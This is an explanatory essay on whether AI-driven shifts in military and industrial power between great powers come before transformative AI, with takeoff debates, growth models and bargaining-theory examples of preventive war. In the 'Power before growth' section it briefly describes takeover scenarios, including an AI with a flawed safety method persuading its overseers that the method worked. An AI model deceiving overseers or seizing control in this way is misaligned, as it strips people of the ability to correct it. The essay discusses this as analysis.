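# Great-power rivalry and shifts in military and industrial power on the way to transformative AI

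## What the question asks and the terms it uses

Great-power rivalry over artificial intelligence (AI) is the competition among the most powerful states, today chiefly the United States and China, to gain economic and military strength from AI. Researchers disagree about whether this competition will shift power between states before AI transforms the world. Some expect states to compete over AI, and fairly limited AI systems to change which of them can out-produce and out-fight the others, well before then. Others expect little change of this kind before the transformation, or expect companies to bring the transformation about for commercial reasons. The answer matters for the risk of war and for whether people will keep control of AI. Part of the disagreement comes from writers using the same words to mean different things.

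### Terms for AI and its effects

Transformative AI is AI whose effect on the world is at least as large as that of the Industrial Revolution. The idea goes back to *Some background on our views regarding advanced artificial intelligence*, a 2016 post by the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. One of its examples is AI that could do, unaided and at about the cost of human workers, the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016. Muehlhauser's *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* charts six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history, and they changed much more after the Industrial Revolution than around the Black Death or the two world wars. On these measures, the arrival of transformative AI would be a larger event than a war like that of 1939–45.

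Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019) set a different threshold in *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI*. They use "transformative" for changes on the scale of electricity or nuclear power, and "radically transformative" for changes on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Electricity is a standard example of a general-purpose technology, one that changes many industries and spreads over decades. The arguments about early shifts in power mostly concern AI in the lower of these two categories, such as drone swarms that change warfare but leave the rest of life mostly unchanged.

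Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans. For example, a single AGI system could stand in for a tax lawyer, a chemist and a logistics officer. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) uses a well-educated adult as the standard and scores AI systems from 0% to 100% on tests that psychologists use on people. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, use the most competent humans instead. These different standards help explain why many researchers expect AGI within a decade while a few hold that it already exists.

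AGI is defined by what a system can do, while transformative AI is defined by its effect on the world. An AGI that cost $10,000 per hour of thinking would change few workplaces at first. AI that sped up only a few sciences might be transformative without being general.

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field. It could plan better than any general staff and design weapons better than any laboratory. Many writers expect it to appear through an intelligence explosion, which is rapid AI progress that feeds on itself because AI does the research that improves AI. For example, a laboratory's AI might find a better training method in a month, and the improved AI might find the next one in a week. Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of such a loop are arguably already visible in the work that coding agents do for AI developers.

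Takeoff is the transition from AI with modest effects to AI with overwhelming effects. Some writers, following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, use the word more narrowly for the step from human-level AI to superintelligence. The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed calling takeoff slow if world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one year. Kokotajlo, in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, objects that output is a late and noisy sign. He focuses on the period before the point of no return, the moment after which people can no longer do much to reduce the risk from AI. By his definition, takeoff is slower to the extent that, during this period, small failures give warning, AI systems differ from one another, people are alarmed, several projects are near the front, and new technology has already disrupted the strategic situation. People who believe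 in early power shifts expect something close to the last of these conditions.

### Terms for the power of states

A great power is a state, such as China, that can contest the leading position in world politics. Japan and South Korea are rich and technically advanced but are not great powers. Segal's *The AI Balance of Power* places them among the "middle AI powers", with India, the Gulf states and the European Union.

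The balance of power is the distribution of military and economic strength among states. Computing power is part of that strength. By Segal's figures, the United States had about 75% of the total performance of the world's AI chip clusters in May 2025, and China had 15%. Military-industrial capacity is a state's ability to produce, supply and replace what it needs for war, including chips, energy and factories. It includes civilian industry that the state can turn to military use. For instance, China practises amphibious landings with civilian vehicle ferries, many of which it modifies for possible military service, according to *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, a post on an online forum.

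Bostrom's term "decisive strategic advantage" means a lead large enough for one actor to dominate all others. History has no clear example. In the discussion under KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading-group post on Bostrom's chapter, one participant proposed the Spanish in Mexico and Peru, where a few hundred men defeated empires. Others replied that the Spanish owed much of their success to epidemics and large numbers of local allies. There were similar doubts about the American atomic monopoly of 1945, since the Soviet Union had survived the loss of much of its territory and industry in 1941–42 and might have survived the loss of some cities too.

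Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) describes how a country could gain such a lead through economic growth rather than military force. If growth speeds up as an economy gets larger, a country or trading bloc with more than half of world output could in principle keep extending its lead over everyone else. The main obstacle is that other countries copy the leader.

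### Order, cause and danger

People in this debate often make three claims together. The first is that rivalry over AI, and the shifts in power that weaker AI causes, come before transformative AI. The second is that rivalry and power shifts help to bring transformative AI about, for instance because governments spend heavily for fear of falling behind. The third is that rivalry and power shifts raise the risk of catastrophe. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) links a power shift to a danger when it warns that AI developments could upset the balance of power and make great-power conflict more likely. Each claim needs its own evidence, because each can be true while the others are false.

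A shift in military power can come before transformative AI without hastening it or making it more dangerous. For example, cheap autonomous drones might let a small army hold off a large one. General staffs might then adapt over a few years without a war, while a company that sells software to offices and hospitals reaches transformative AI when it would have anyway.

Kokotajlo's historical parallel is also about the order of events. By 1700 European states ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, but growth in world output did not clearly pick up until around 1850. Conquest therefore came first, but whether it caused industrialisation is a separate dispute among historians.

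The causal claim is harder to isolate because rivalry must exist before it can cause anything. But the claim could hold without a shift in power. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. If such a programme succeeded in one leap, fear of a rival would have produced the technology before weaker AI had strengthened any army or economy. The programme might not even have raised the risk. Some advocates of racing argue that a country with a comfortable lead can slow down and work on safety.

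Danger can also arise on its own. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* describes a state that sees a rival about to gain technologies that would make retaliation impossible, and concludes that it should start a war first. This motive could arise in the middle of takeoff, without any earlier shift in power, and even if companies had built the AI purely for profit.

"Danger" covers several risks. Rendall and colleagues separate three risks of a race: a rival may overtake the state that started it, the race may trigger a war, and people may lose control of the AI. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists loss of control, war between great powers, misuse by rogue actors and lasting authoritarian rule as separate risks. Allan Dafoe's 2018 research agenda for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford had already named shifts in national power, strategic instability and a race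 that sacrifices safety as distinct problems. The distinctions matter in practice because a measure against one risk may worsen another. For example, a government that slows its programme to make it safer may also make a rival more likely to get ahead.

### Which shifts in power count

Some shifts in power have nothing to do with AI. China's industrial growth over recent decades gave it factories and shipyards that would have altered the military balance in Asia even if nobody had trained a large AI model. The forum post on Taiwan argues that a war over the island could break out before either side takes AGI seriously. Such a war would come before transformative AI, but it would not be evidence that weaker AI shifts power.

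A simple test is whether the shift would have happened if AI had stopped improving some years ago. The answer is yes for the shipyards and no for a military advantage that rests on an AI system able to break into an opponent's networks. Many cases are mixed. In *AI and International Security*, a paper from the AI developer OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) write that unmanned systems combined with digital operations in the war in Ukraine have undermined old assumptions about the survival of large weapons platforms. Those systems depend heavily on cheap electronics as well as on AI. AI and the other causes can also reinforce each other. For example, Forethought suggests that China might come to lead in AI if superintelligence turns out to require a massive industrial build-up.

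For the same reason, the rivalry between the United States and China does not settle the question. The two were at odds over trade and Taiwan before governments paid much attention to AI, so their rivalry would have come before transformative AI however AI developed. Even when they compete openly over AI, they may be seeking something other than transformative AI. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), which recalls how industrialising nations pulled ahead of the rest, announces a policy of American AI "dominance" through innovation, infrastructure, deregulation and technology exports. A government could pursue all of that to win markets. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, reports that AGI is becoming a higher priority in Beijing but does not guide the field there as it does in Silicon Valley. Rendall and colleagues doubt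 that a race to superintelligence has begun.

A lag in one weapon is usually too small to count as a shift in power here. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a 2024 essay from Situational Awareness, Leopold Aschenbrenner observes that a state behind in stealth or hypersonic missiles can compensate with other strengths, but argues that a state behind in superintelligence could not. Nuclear weapons are a useful reference point between these extremes. As Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone note, they changed the calculations of great powers suddenly and irreversibly, but affected far fewer parts of life than electricity did.

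How long a lead lasts matters as much as how large it is. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, models two economies with gaps between them in AI quality, deployment and hardware. In some simulations the follower imitates and invests, and the gaps close. In others the leader's wider use of AI generates data and income that it uses to build still better AI, and a modest lead grows into dominance. An intelligence explosion is sufficient but not necessary for dominance.

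It is reasonable to count a shift as large enough if it changes what a great power could expect from a war, or from a long contest of production, against its main rival, and if the rival cannot undo the change by copying or by spending elsewhere before transformative AI arrives. A somewhat better missile would not meet this threshold, but a reliable way of finding nuclear-armed submarines would, because several states rely on hiding them for deterrence. A large and lasting change in shares of world output would also qualify. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Forethought calculates that a similar rise would take the United States from roughly a quarter to about 70%. In February 2026, Pruet and colleagues judged that AI had not yet qualitatively changed the foundations of national power.

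There is also an upper limit on the size of the AI-caused power shifts this question covers. Under Open Philanthropy's definition, autonomous weapons or surveillance can count as transformative AI if they drive a change as great as the Industrial Revolution. An AI-caused power shift of that size could not come before transformative AI, because the AI that caused it would already count as transformative.

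The choice of milestone can also reverse the apparent order. Suppose AGI is first built one year, armies start using it the next, and world economic growth accelerates three years after that. Power would shift after AGI but before the economic transformation, so two people using different milestones may both be right even if they seem to disagree about whether the shift comes first. The claim that power shifts first is most informative when it concerns AI weaker than AGI.

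### Why the order matters

Governments prepare for what they can see coming. If weaker AI shifts power first, changes in weapons, production and computing will give them some notice, though perhaps not much. Pruet and colleagues imagine AI speeding up progress in undersea sensing tenfold from 2030. By the time the last of the twelve new American submarines first deployed, the science of detection would already have passed the level expected at the end of their service life. If weaker AI doesn't shift power first, governments won't get this kind of notice. Economic statistics may not replace it, since according to Kokotajlo the point of no return could come years before growth picks up. In Sytsma's simulations, a follower gains much more by acting while it is only slightly behind the leader.

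The order also affects who builds the technology. Early alarm about the balance of power would give governments a reason to fund AI projects, direct them and keep them secret. Without that alarm, companies would be more likely to build transformative AI, and they already understand their systems better than regulators do. Safety would then depend largely on the companies' commercial incentives and on whatever rules states had set by then.

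The two cases call for different preparations. States can prepare for an early shift in power by setting up channels for communicating in a crisis, protecting their deterrents and tracking each other's capacity. Pruet and colleagues suggest measuring how much AI output a country can sustain and how quickly it could turn its computers to national purposes in an emergency. These steps would help less if transformative AI arrived suddenly, and work on controlling AI would have to be finished beforehand. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, discusses a version of this choice, namely whether the greatest risks lie in the ambiguous period before AGI or in the race itself.

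### Kinds of evidence

Nobody has observed an undisputed case of transformative AI, so the evidence is indirect. Theory can show what follows from stated assumptions. Sytsma's model, for example, assumes that AGI replaces human labour perfectly, and it omits loss of control. There are real shifts in power in history, but few of them, and Kokotajlo himself warns against relying heavily on the European conquests. Measurements of spending, chips and production show where states stand now, but Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than aircraft or missiles.

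Forecasts put probabilities on wars and on dates for advanced AI. Forecasters often put little effort into these estimates. Open Philanthropy complained in 2016 that experts in surveys mostly gave off-the-cuff answers. War games and simulated crises let researchers watch how people or AI models act in a situation that has not occurred, but do not show how likely that situation is. Expert interviews help identify what officials worry about, but none of the national security specialists who spoke to Pruet and colleagues expressed confidence that they could predict how AI would change relations between states.

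## Whether weaker AI would shift power before transformative AI arrives

Writers on AI have four main accounts of how the power of states might change before transformative AI arrives. Paul Christiano expects merely powerful AI to change economies and armies some years before very powerful AI exists. Daniel Kokotajlo thinks political and military effects could come before any rise in economic growth. People who expect a fast takeoff think a few companies will automate their own research while the outside world changes little until transformative AI arrives. Researchers who study how armies adopt new technology expect armies and industries to need decades to absorb AI. The accounts differ mainly on how steadily AI's usefulness grows with its abilities and how long people take to put it to use.

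### Merely powerful AI first

Christiano argued in his 2018 post *Takeoff Speeds* that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one. It would still transform the world, with growth almost as fast and military capabilities almost as great. The same reasoning applies to the system before that, so large effects should begin several years earlier. He therefore bases his test for a slow takeoff on how fast world output doubles. He opposes the view that growth would jump from 3% a year to 3,000% without a period at 30% in between.

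Christiano supports the argument by pointing to incentives. If a firm can raise a certain sum to train an AI able to take over the world, then six months earlier it would have been profitable for someone to raise half as much for an AI that could only transform the world. Developers also design their systems to be useful at every stage, so their usefulness should not jump suddenly. The label "slow" can mislead, because Christiano has in mind a process of a few years, in which AI has large effects well before superintelligence.

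The account depends on usefulness rising fairly smoothly with ability, and on people being able to put each generation of AI to work before a much better one replaces it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned of extinction from AI, rejects both assumptions. He argues that two nearly identical designs can have very different effects. A nuclear pile just below the critical point gives almost no power. AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, was good enough to start replacing other methods, but its predecessor was not. Chimpanzees have brains much like ours but no advanced technology. Christiano replies that evolution never selected chimpanzees for skill at technology, whereas developers constantly select AI for usefulness.

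Yudkowsky also objects that rules and bureaucracy hold the economy back more than a shortage of ideas does. An AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day saves little time if approval takes months. Output could then stay on trend until an AI was strong enough to ignore the rules. Even Christiano gives a fast takeoff about one chance in three, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary of their debate.

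Economic modelling partly supports Christiano. Pruet and colleagues cite a model from the research group Epoch AI in which AI doubles world productivity in three years if AGI needs a training run only 2,500 times larger than the largest so far. Some of those gains come before AI can do every task. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) examines nine objections to very fast growth, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and finds most unlikely to be decisive. It concludes that explosive growth is plausible once AI can broadly replace human labour, but advises against high confidence because nobody knows how strictly governments would regulate or how much physical bottlenecks would limit growth.

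Even if Christiano is right about growth, the balance of power would not necessarily shift, because a shift requires some powers to grow faster than others. If every great power's output doubled along with the world's, none would gain on the others.

### From output to military strength

Suppose two states start with equal output. The first doubles its output in four years, which is about 19% a year, while the second grows by 3% a year. After four years the first produces about 1.8 times as much as the second. If the first doubles its output again in the fifth year, while the second still grows by 3%, it produces about 3.5 times as much.

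Military strength would change much more slowly, because armies fight mostly with what they already own. Suppose each state spends 3% of its output on arms and starts with equipment worth twenty years of its initial spending, and none of its equipment wears out.

| | Start | After 4 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output of the first state | 100 | 200 | 400 |
| Output of the second state | 100 | 113 | 116 |
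| Ratio of output | 1.0 | 1.8 | 3.5 |
| Ratio of military equipment | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.2 |

The second state could match the first state's arms spending in the fourth year by spending about 5% of its output instead of 3%, which many states could bear. In the fifth year it would need to spend more than 10%. The first state could also mobilise. If it put a tenth of its fifth-year output into arms and the second state did nothing, the first state's stock of equipment would be about 1.6 times as large as the second's.

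These figures leave out quality. A small amount of much better equipment could outweigh a large stock of older equipment. They also treat all output as alike. A boom in legal advice and office software would raise the first line of the table without giving an army more shells, while a boom in robots, chips and electricity would help the army directly. In this example, a large economic gap could therefore open while the military gap stayed modest, at least for a few years.

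Over a longer period the gap could widen by itself if larger economies grow faster, the possibility that Forethought raises. Its model gives output at time *t* as *Y*(*t*) = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*), where *Y*₀ is output at the start and *k* is a constant. In this model an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size. Take two states, one 10% larger than the other, growing at first by 3.3% and 3% a year. After twenty years the larger one is 29% ahead. After thirty years it is eleven times as large. (About four months later its output would be infinite, so the formula can describe only part of the path.)

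Trade weakens this result. If the smaller states trade freely with one another, their combined size determines their growth, and a country with a quarter of world output cannot outgrow the rest by ending trade with them. Cutting off trade would also be expensive, since no country can make advanced chips by itself. In Forethought's illustration, output initially falls to a third of its previous level.

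Copying is the main obstacle to one country outgrowing the rest of the world, and it would be hard to stop. American companies would compete to sell AI services abroad, and their systems might instruct German workers in German factories to build new kinds of robots. Germany would then have the robots, and each generation would build the next one there. In an essay about the period after AGI, Forethought concludes that a leader could probably outgrow the world only through a concerted effort to stop technology from spreading. Before AGI, trade and copying would work in the same way, and the feedback that widens the gap between economies would be weaker.

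### Power before growth

Kokotajlo argues against watching growth because AI might cause faster growth and a point of no return at different times. The two might result from different AI abilities, after different delays. Anyone who expects them to arrive together has to show that the abilities are closely related and the delays are similar. Kokotajlo does not claim that the point of no return must come first.

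In his takeover scenarios, an AI gains political or military control before it has done much for the economy. The skills needed for politics or war may be easier to develop than the skills to speed up a whole economy. Cost could also favour this order. To raise world growth, AI has to be cheaper than human workers in a great many jobs, but a single system that costs a million dollars a day to run could be the power behind a political faction. New products also need testing, factories and customers, which can take longer than a war or a political struggle.

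If its developers had used a faulty safety method, the AI might not need to fight. It would only have to convince the people in charge that the method had worked and that the critics were paranoid, as many respected people would probably be saying already. Humans with weaker AI could bring about the same result, for instance if a company or government that dismissed the risks used its latest system to win the argument.

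His scenario of hoarded technology is closer to a contest between states. In a cold war between superpowers, most of the best AI research might not be for sale. Governments could use it to plan operations or design weapons, but businesses would not receive it, so world output would not rise.

Deployment lags could have a similar effect without any secrecy. If a new technology takes several years to spread widely enough to affect world output, robots and self-driving cars would still be spreading when far better AI arrived, and growth might then jump from 3% a year to 300%. People could still have plenty of warning, because they would have seen profitable weaker systems and rapid research for years. Research tools might also improve so quickly that, by the time one generation has raised growth, a later and more dangerous one already exists.

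One objection is that there are many more ways for AI to be useful than to cause a point of no return, so some extra growth should come first. Kokotajlo answers that speeding up world growth might require automating about 30% of human tasks, and that by then AI could probably also cause at least one point of no return. If so, the danger could arrive as early as the growth, but would not necessarily arrive before it. Christiano remained unconvinced for another reason. He expects AI products to have much shorter development cycles than past products, so companies could deploy them, and growth could rise, in the months or years before substantially better versions appeared.

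Many of these scenarios also do not shift power between states. When an AI takes control of a government, or persuasion tools ruin public debate, no rival country necessarily becomes stronger. An AI that could seize a great power would very likely count as transformative itself. The scenarios of hoarding and deployment lags are therefore more relevant to early power shifts than the takeover scenarios. They make it plausible that a state could gain strength that economic statistics miss, though they do not show that the gain would be large.

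### Research that automates itself

People who expect a fast takeoff think AI will change AI companies long before it changes other workplaces. Much AI research consists of writing code and running experiments on computers the company already owns, and a company can use its own new system the day it works. Yudkowsky expects laboratory prototypes to be far ahead of anything on the market when the decisive step comes. This view depends on automated research continuing to produce large improvements without waiting for new chips, experiments or factories.

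Tom Davidson's *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* estimates how long AI would take to go from readily doing 20% of the cognitive tasks in the world economy to doing all of them. If AGI arrives by 2100, he gives about a 10% chance that this takes less than three months, 25% less than a year, 50% less than three years and 80% less than ten. These times are short partly because he expects AI to automate more than 20% of AI research by the time it can do 20% of tasks elsewhere. For the period from 20% to 100% of AI research, the chance of less than three years falls to about 30%. These are one person's judgements, and he calls the three-month figure especially fragile. Even so, a median of three years would leave militaries little time to reorganise around the weaker systems.

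In Situational Awareness, Leopold Aschenbrenner claims that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as militarily decisive as the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in 1991. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and had had time to dig in. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours, with 292 dead and 31 tanks lost, against 20,000 to 50,000 dead and more than 3,000 tanks lost on the Iraqi side. Aschenbrenner attributes this outcome to the coalition's lead of 20 to 30 years in sensors, guided munitions, stealth and similar equipment.

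The speed of research links the two cases. Aschenbrenner expects billions of automated scientists and engineers to produce a century's worth of military progress in less than ten years. If it took exactly ten years, a lead of two or three years would equal 20 to 30 years of ordinary progress, the same as in 1991. A one-year lead would equal only ten years, so the lower end of his claim requires faster progress. He thinks even a few months might be enough in a rapid intelligence explosion.

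The comparison with Iraq is imperfect because the coalition had already built its weapons and trained people to use them by 1991, whereas a state with newly built superintelligence would at first have only designs. Aschenbrenner admits that many frictions could slow things down, but argues that superhuman hacking and limited drone swarms might disable an opponent before any wide deployment, and that robot factories would later multiply quickly enough to supply billions of drones. The claim about factories is more doubtful, since they depend on materials and energy as well as intelligence. Politics can also limit what even an overwhelming technical advantage achieves. The United States had one in Afghanistan and still withdrew in 2021, because it was fighting for limited aims and would commit only limited resources to them.

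A follower might also catch up by theft or imitation. Aschenbrenner thinks China could steal the key algorithms, and notes that in the past decade China has built about as much new electricity capacity as the United States has in total. Kokotajlo expects theft to become harder later. In a comment on the Forethought essay, he argued that once AI does the research, no human employee will hold the important secrets, so spies will have nobody to recruit. Even a small country with a large enough head start could then outgrow the rest of the world, provided nobody attacked it or imposed a strong embargo. But if software progress slowed while the leader was still building factories, the follower might obtain nearly equal AI before the leader's industrial advantage became large.

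A decisive lead may not require a fast takeoff. In AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo accepted Christiano's picture of an Industrial Revolution running 10 to 100 times faster and still gave a chance of more than 30% that a single project could dominate the world if it chose to. At those speeds, thirty years of industrial progress would take between about four months and three years. But the 30% deserves little weight now, because within a few months Kokotajlo decided that one of his key arguments had an important flaw, as he explains in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*.

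Even in the fast-takeoff account, rivalry between the United States and China could become intense in the years before transformative AI, well before either army is much stronger. Aschenbrenner expects soaring AI revenues and companies worth $10 trillion to alert both Washington and Beijing.

### Armies that absorb AI slowly

The political scientist Michael Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, compares AI to electricity or the combustion engine rather than to a weapon. He argues that the effect of such a technology depends at least as much on how organisations use it as on the technology itself. His "adoption capacity" theory uses a military innovation's cost and how much it disrupts the organisation adopting it to predict how fast it will spread. The American military's Project Maven, which uses AI to analyse drone video, was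 fairly easy to adopt because it didn't threaten anyone's career. Horowitz blames bureaucratic resistance for the lack of funding to put the X-47B, a drone that could take off from and land on aircraft carriers by itself, into production.

Horowitz leaves open who would gain. If the useful algorithms are close to commercial ones, many countries will soon have them, and the gap between strong and weak militaries will narrow. If they come from secret military research, or need computing power that only the richest countries can afford, the first to adopt them will keep an advantage for longer. An early shift in power might therefore favour middle powers with good software companies and small populations. Swarms of cheap drones could also help them.

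Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *Engines of Power*, agree that AI is a general-purpose technology but doubt that it will narrow the gap between stronger and weaker powers. They expect its military effects to be spread over many uses, such as logistics, communications and intelligence, and to come partly through higher industrial productivity. Each use needs its own changes in equipment, skills and organisation. A military that can draw on a strong civilian AI industry can make these changes in all of these areas, while one that only buys a few systems cannot. Their main evidence is the electrification of armies and navies, which took decades. If AI followed the same timetable from the start of the deep-learning boom in the early 2010s, its largest military effects might not arrive until around the 2050s.

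This account assumes that people and institutions, rather than the technology, determine the pace of change. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, shares this view. He told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on the military depends mainly "on the assimilation process", and compared an unprepared military to a person at a feast whose jaw is wired shut.

An obvious objection to the comparison with electricity is that AI can help with its own adoption. An AI system can write the software that connects it to older equipment, plan a new supply system and train the staff. Its use is also spreading quickly. Pruet and colleagues estimated in February 2026 that about one person in ten was using large AI models, which had hardly existed as products four years earlier. Ding and Dafoe warn against confusing rapid progress in a technology with its rapid adoption by armies, and soldiers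 can use chatbots without their army having reorganised around AI. But Ding and Dafoe also accept that a single historical case is limited evidence, and that AI's autonomy sets it apart from electricity. The date in the 2050s is better read as an illustration than as a forecast.

Horowitz's analysis covers only AI systems that each do one task, though people sometimes apply it more broadly. He limited it this way because experts in 2018 disagreed about whether AGI was near or centuries away. General models now do much of what he assigned to specialised ones. His point about resistance from officers whose status is at stake applies to any type of AI, and there is no technical fix for that resistance.

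If industry and government take decades to absorb AI, they delay both its military effects and the transformation itself. Power could then still shift gradually over those decades, before the transformation. If absorption is slow only until AGI arrives and then very fast, little power would shift beforehand, and the diffusion account would imply the same forecast as the fast-takeoff account.

### Faster science and long-lived fleets

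The submarine example from Pruet and colleagues combines fast research with slow military institutions. If AI made research on undersea sensing ten times faster from 2030, the field would make a hundred years of ordinary progress by 2040, reaching the level planners had expected in 2130. On the paper's figures, this is fifty years beyond the level expected when the last of the new American submarines retires, which implies retirement around 2080.

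The conclusion depends heavily on how much research speeds up. At ten times the normal speed, research would reach the level expected for 2080 as early as 2035, and at five times, it would do so in 2040. At twice the normal speed, research in 2040 would be where planners had expected it to be in 2050, well within the period for which they designed the fleet. Navies would therefore already know how to handle a modest acceleration.

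Pruet and colleagues cite research that makes the example more than hypothetical. Scientists are using AI to separate faint magnetic signals from background noise and combine readings from several kinds of sensor. AI may also help find superconductors that work at higher temperatures, which would make very sensitive magnetic detectors easier to use at sea. Nobody had confirmed such a breakthrough when the paper appeared in February 2026. Whether nuclear deterrence would survive such a change is a separate question.

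Scientists disagree about how much AI will speed up their work. Microsoft's chief executive hopes to compress the next 250 years of chemistry and materials science into 25, a tenfold speedup. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan think AI could even slow science down if it helps wrong theories make better predictions, so that researchers keep those theories longer. Pruet and colleagues think the case for acceleration is growing stronger, but they found very few measurements of the acceleration itself.

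A state that knows how to detect submarines must still manufacture the sensors, place them across large areas of ocean and keep them working, and these steps face the same delays as any other military programme. The submarines' owner could also use AI to make them quieter or to deceive the sensors. But the two sides face unequal delays. A state can add a sensor network to its existing forces, while its opponent may have to replace a fleet that took decades to plan and build. An early shift in power is most plausible where this imbalance exists, because the side that gains does not have to reorganise its whole military first.

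### Whether abilities arrive together

Much of the disagreement is about whether AI will become good at everything at about the same time. Kokotajlo argues that if the important skills are closely related, AI may go quickly from doing nothing important to doing everything well, which would make a fast takeoff more likely. If the skills are not closely related, those that matter in war may come before or after those that raise economic growth.

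The evidence so far is mixed. Pruet and colleagues observe that the leading models have tended to improve at mathematics, coding and writing together, so the group that first passes one threshold may be the first to pass many. They also describe "spiky" AI, which has extraordinary abilities in narrow areas such as cyber security. Such a system could change what a state expects from a war without changing most of the economy.

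Small improvements could also have sudden effects. Pruet and colleagues describe military traps in which a move looks attractive and turns out badly only several decisions later. A commander whose AI can reliably look only six decisions ahead may walk into a trap that closes on the seventh, and an opponent whose AI looks seven decisions ahead can set that trap. The two systems might differ only slightly on any ordinary test, and neither would need to be anywhere near AGI.

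Planning software and cyber tools run on computers that armies already have. They don't need the factories that slow the growth example or the ocean sensors that slow the submarine one, but commanders still have to trust these tools. If weaker AI shifts power early, it will probably do so first in planning and cyber operations.

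## Why a shift in power could lead to war

States can adjust to a shift in power peacefully if the declining state makes concessions as its rival grows stronger, and both then avoid the damage of a war. Political scientists have therefore tried to explain why states sometimes fight anyway. Their main explanation for wars over a coming shift is that a rising state cannot make a believable promise about how it will behave once it is strong. This explanation is older than the debate about AI, but it helps identify which AI-driven shifts would be dangerous.

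### The commitment problem

War destroys some of what both sides want. A state with an 80% chance of winning should therefore be willing to settle for roughly 80% of what is in dispute, and its opponent should prefer the other 20% to a fight it will probably lose. In *Rationalist explanations for war*, Fearon (1995) showed that settlements better than war exist under very broad conditions, and that essentially two things could keep rational leaders from reaching one. The first is private information. Each side knows its own strength and resolve better than the other does, and has reasons to bluff. The second is the commitment problem. No world authority enforces agreements between states, so a settlement fails if one side will later want to break it and the other can foresee this.

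Preventive war, in which a state attacks now because it expects to be weaker later, results from the commitment problem. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) explains how this can happen even when neither side is mistaken or badly informed. A declining state that is still stronger could use force to secure a certain share of what is in dispute for good, so its rising opponent must offer at least that much to avoid war. If the rising state cannot hand over so much at once, it has to promise further concessions later. By then it will be strong enough to break the promise, and Powell concludes that it will certainly want to if the shift in power is large and fast enough. The declining state foresees this and attacks while it is still stronger.

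Powell finds the same mechanism in two other kinds of conflict: pre-emptive attacks, where striking first brings such an advantage that power shifts suddenly to the attacker, and disputes over something that itself affects future power. Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, could become an example of the second kind. A concession that gave one side control of the chips would strengthen that side in the next dispute, so it might not end the conflict.

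### A worked example

Suppose two states dispute something that yields benefits worth 1 in every period, such as control of a trade route. Both have a discount factor of 0.9, so a benefit in the next period counts for 90% as much as the same benefit now. The whole stream is therefore worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. If the states fight, the winner takes the whole stream, and each side loses *c* in every period from then on because of the war. The declining state would win a war today with probability 0.5. From the next period on, its rival will be so strong that the declining state expects to get nothing.

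For the declining state, war today is worth 0.5 × 10 − 10*c*, or 5 − 10*c*. Peace is worth at most 1, because the rising state can give up everything in dispute this period but will keep everything afterwards. The declining state therefore fights if 5 − 10*c* is more than 1, that is, if *c* is below 0.4.

| Cost of war per period (*c*) | Value of war now | Highest value of peace | Choice of the declining state |
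|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 | 1 | War |
| 0.3 | 2 | 1 | War |
| 0.4 | 1 | 1 | Indifferent |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | Peace |
| 5 | −45 | 1 | Peace |

With a war cost of 0.1, each side expects 4 from fighting, while a permanent equal split would give each 5. The rising state would gladly promise such a split today, but nothing would stop it from taking 1 instead of 0.5 in the next period.

The size of the shift matters. If the declining state could count on a share *s* of the benefits in every later period, peace would be worth up to 1 + 9*s*. If the cost of war is 0.1, peace is at least as good as war when *s* is one third or more.

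The speed of the shift also matters. Suppose the declining state's chance of winning falls from 0.5 to zero in ten equal steps, again with *c* at 0.1. War in the next period would be worth 3.5 to it, so the rising state would have to concede that much. Waiting is then worth up to 1 + 0.9 × 3.5 = 4.15, more than the 4 from war now, and the peace holds. If the same fall takes only two steps, war in the next period is worth 1.5, waiting is worth at most 2.35, and the declining state attacks.

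States can adjust their bargains as power shifts in many small steps, which is how it will shift if armies and industries absorb AI over decades. They may not be able to do so if one state goes from rough equality to dominance in a year or two. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs, 2018) describes large and rapid shifts in economic power as exceedingly rare, so AI would have to produce very unusual growth to cause a war in this way. A sudden military advantage, for example in cyber operations, could have the same effect without any change in economic output.

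### What nuclear weapons change

A nuclear war could easily do each side damage worth several times the value of whatever they were disputing. If the damage were five times the value of the trade route, the declining state would gain 10 and lose 50 even if it were certain to win, so it would rather give up the route for ever than fight. Nuclear damage therefore reverses the result, provided that the trade route is all the state would lose by not fighting.

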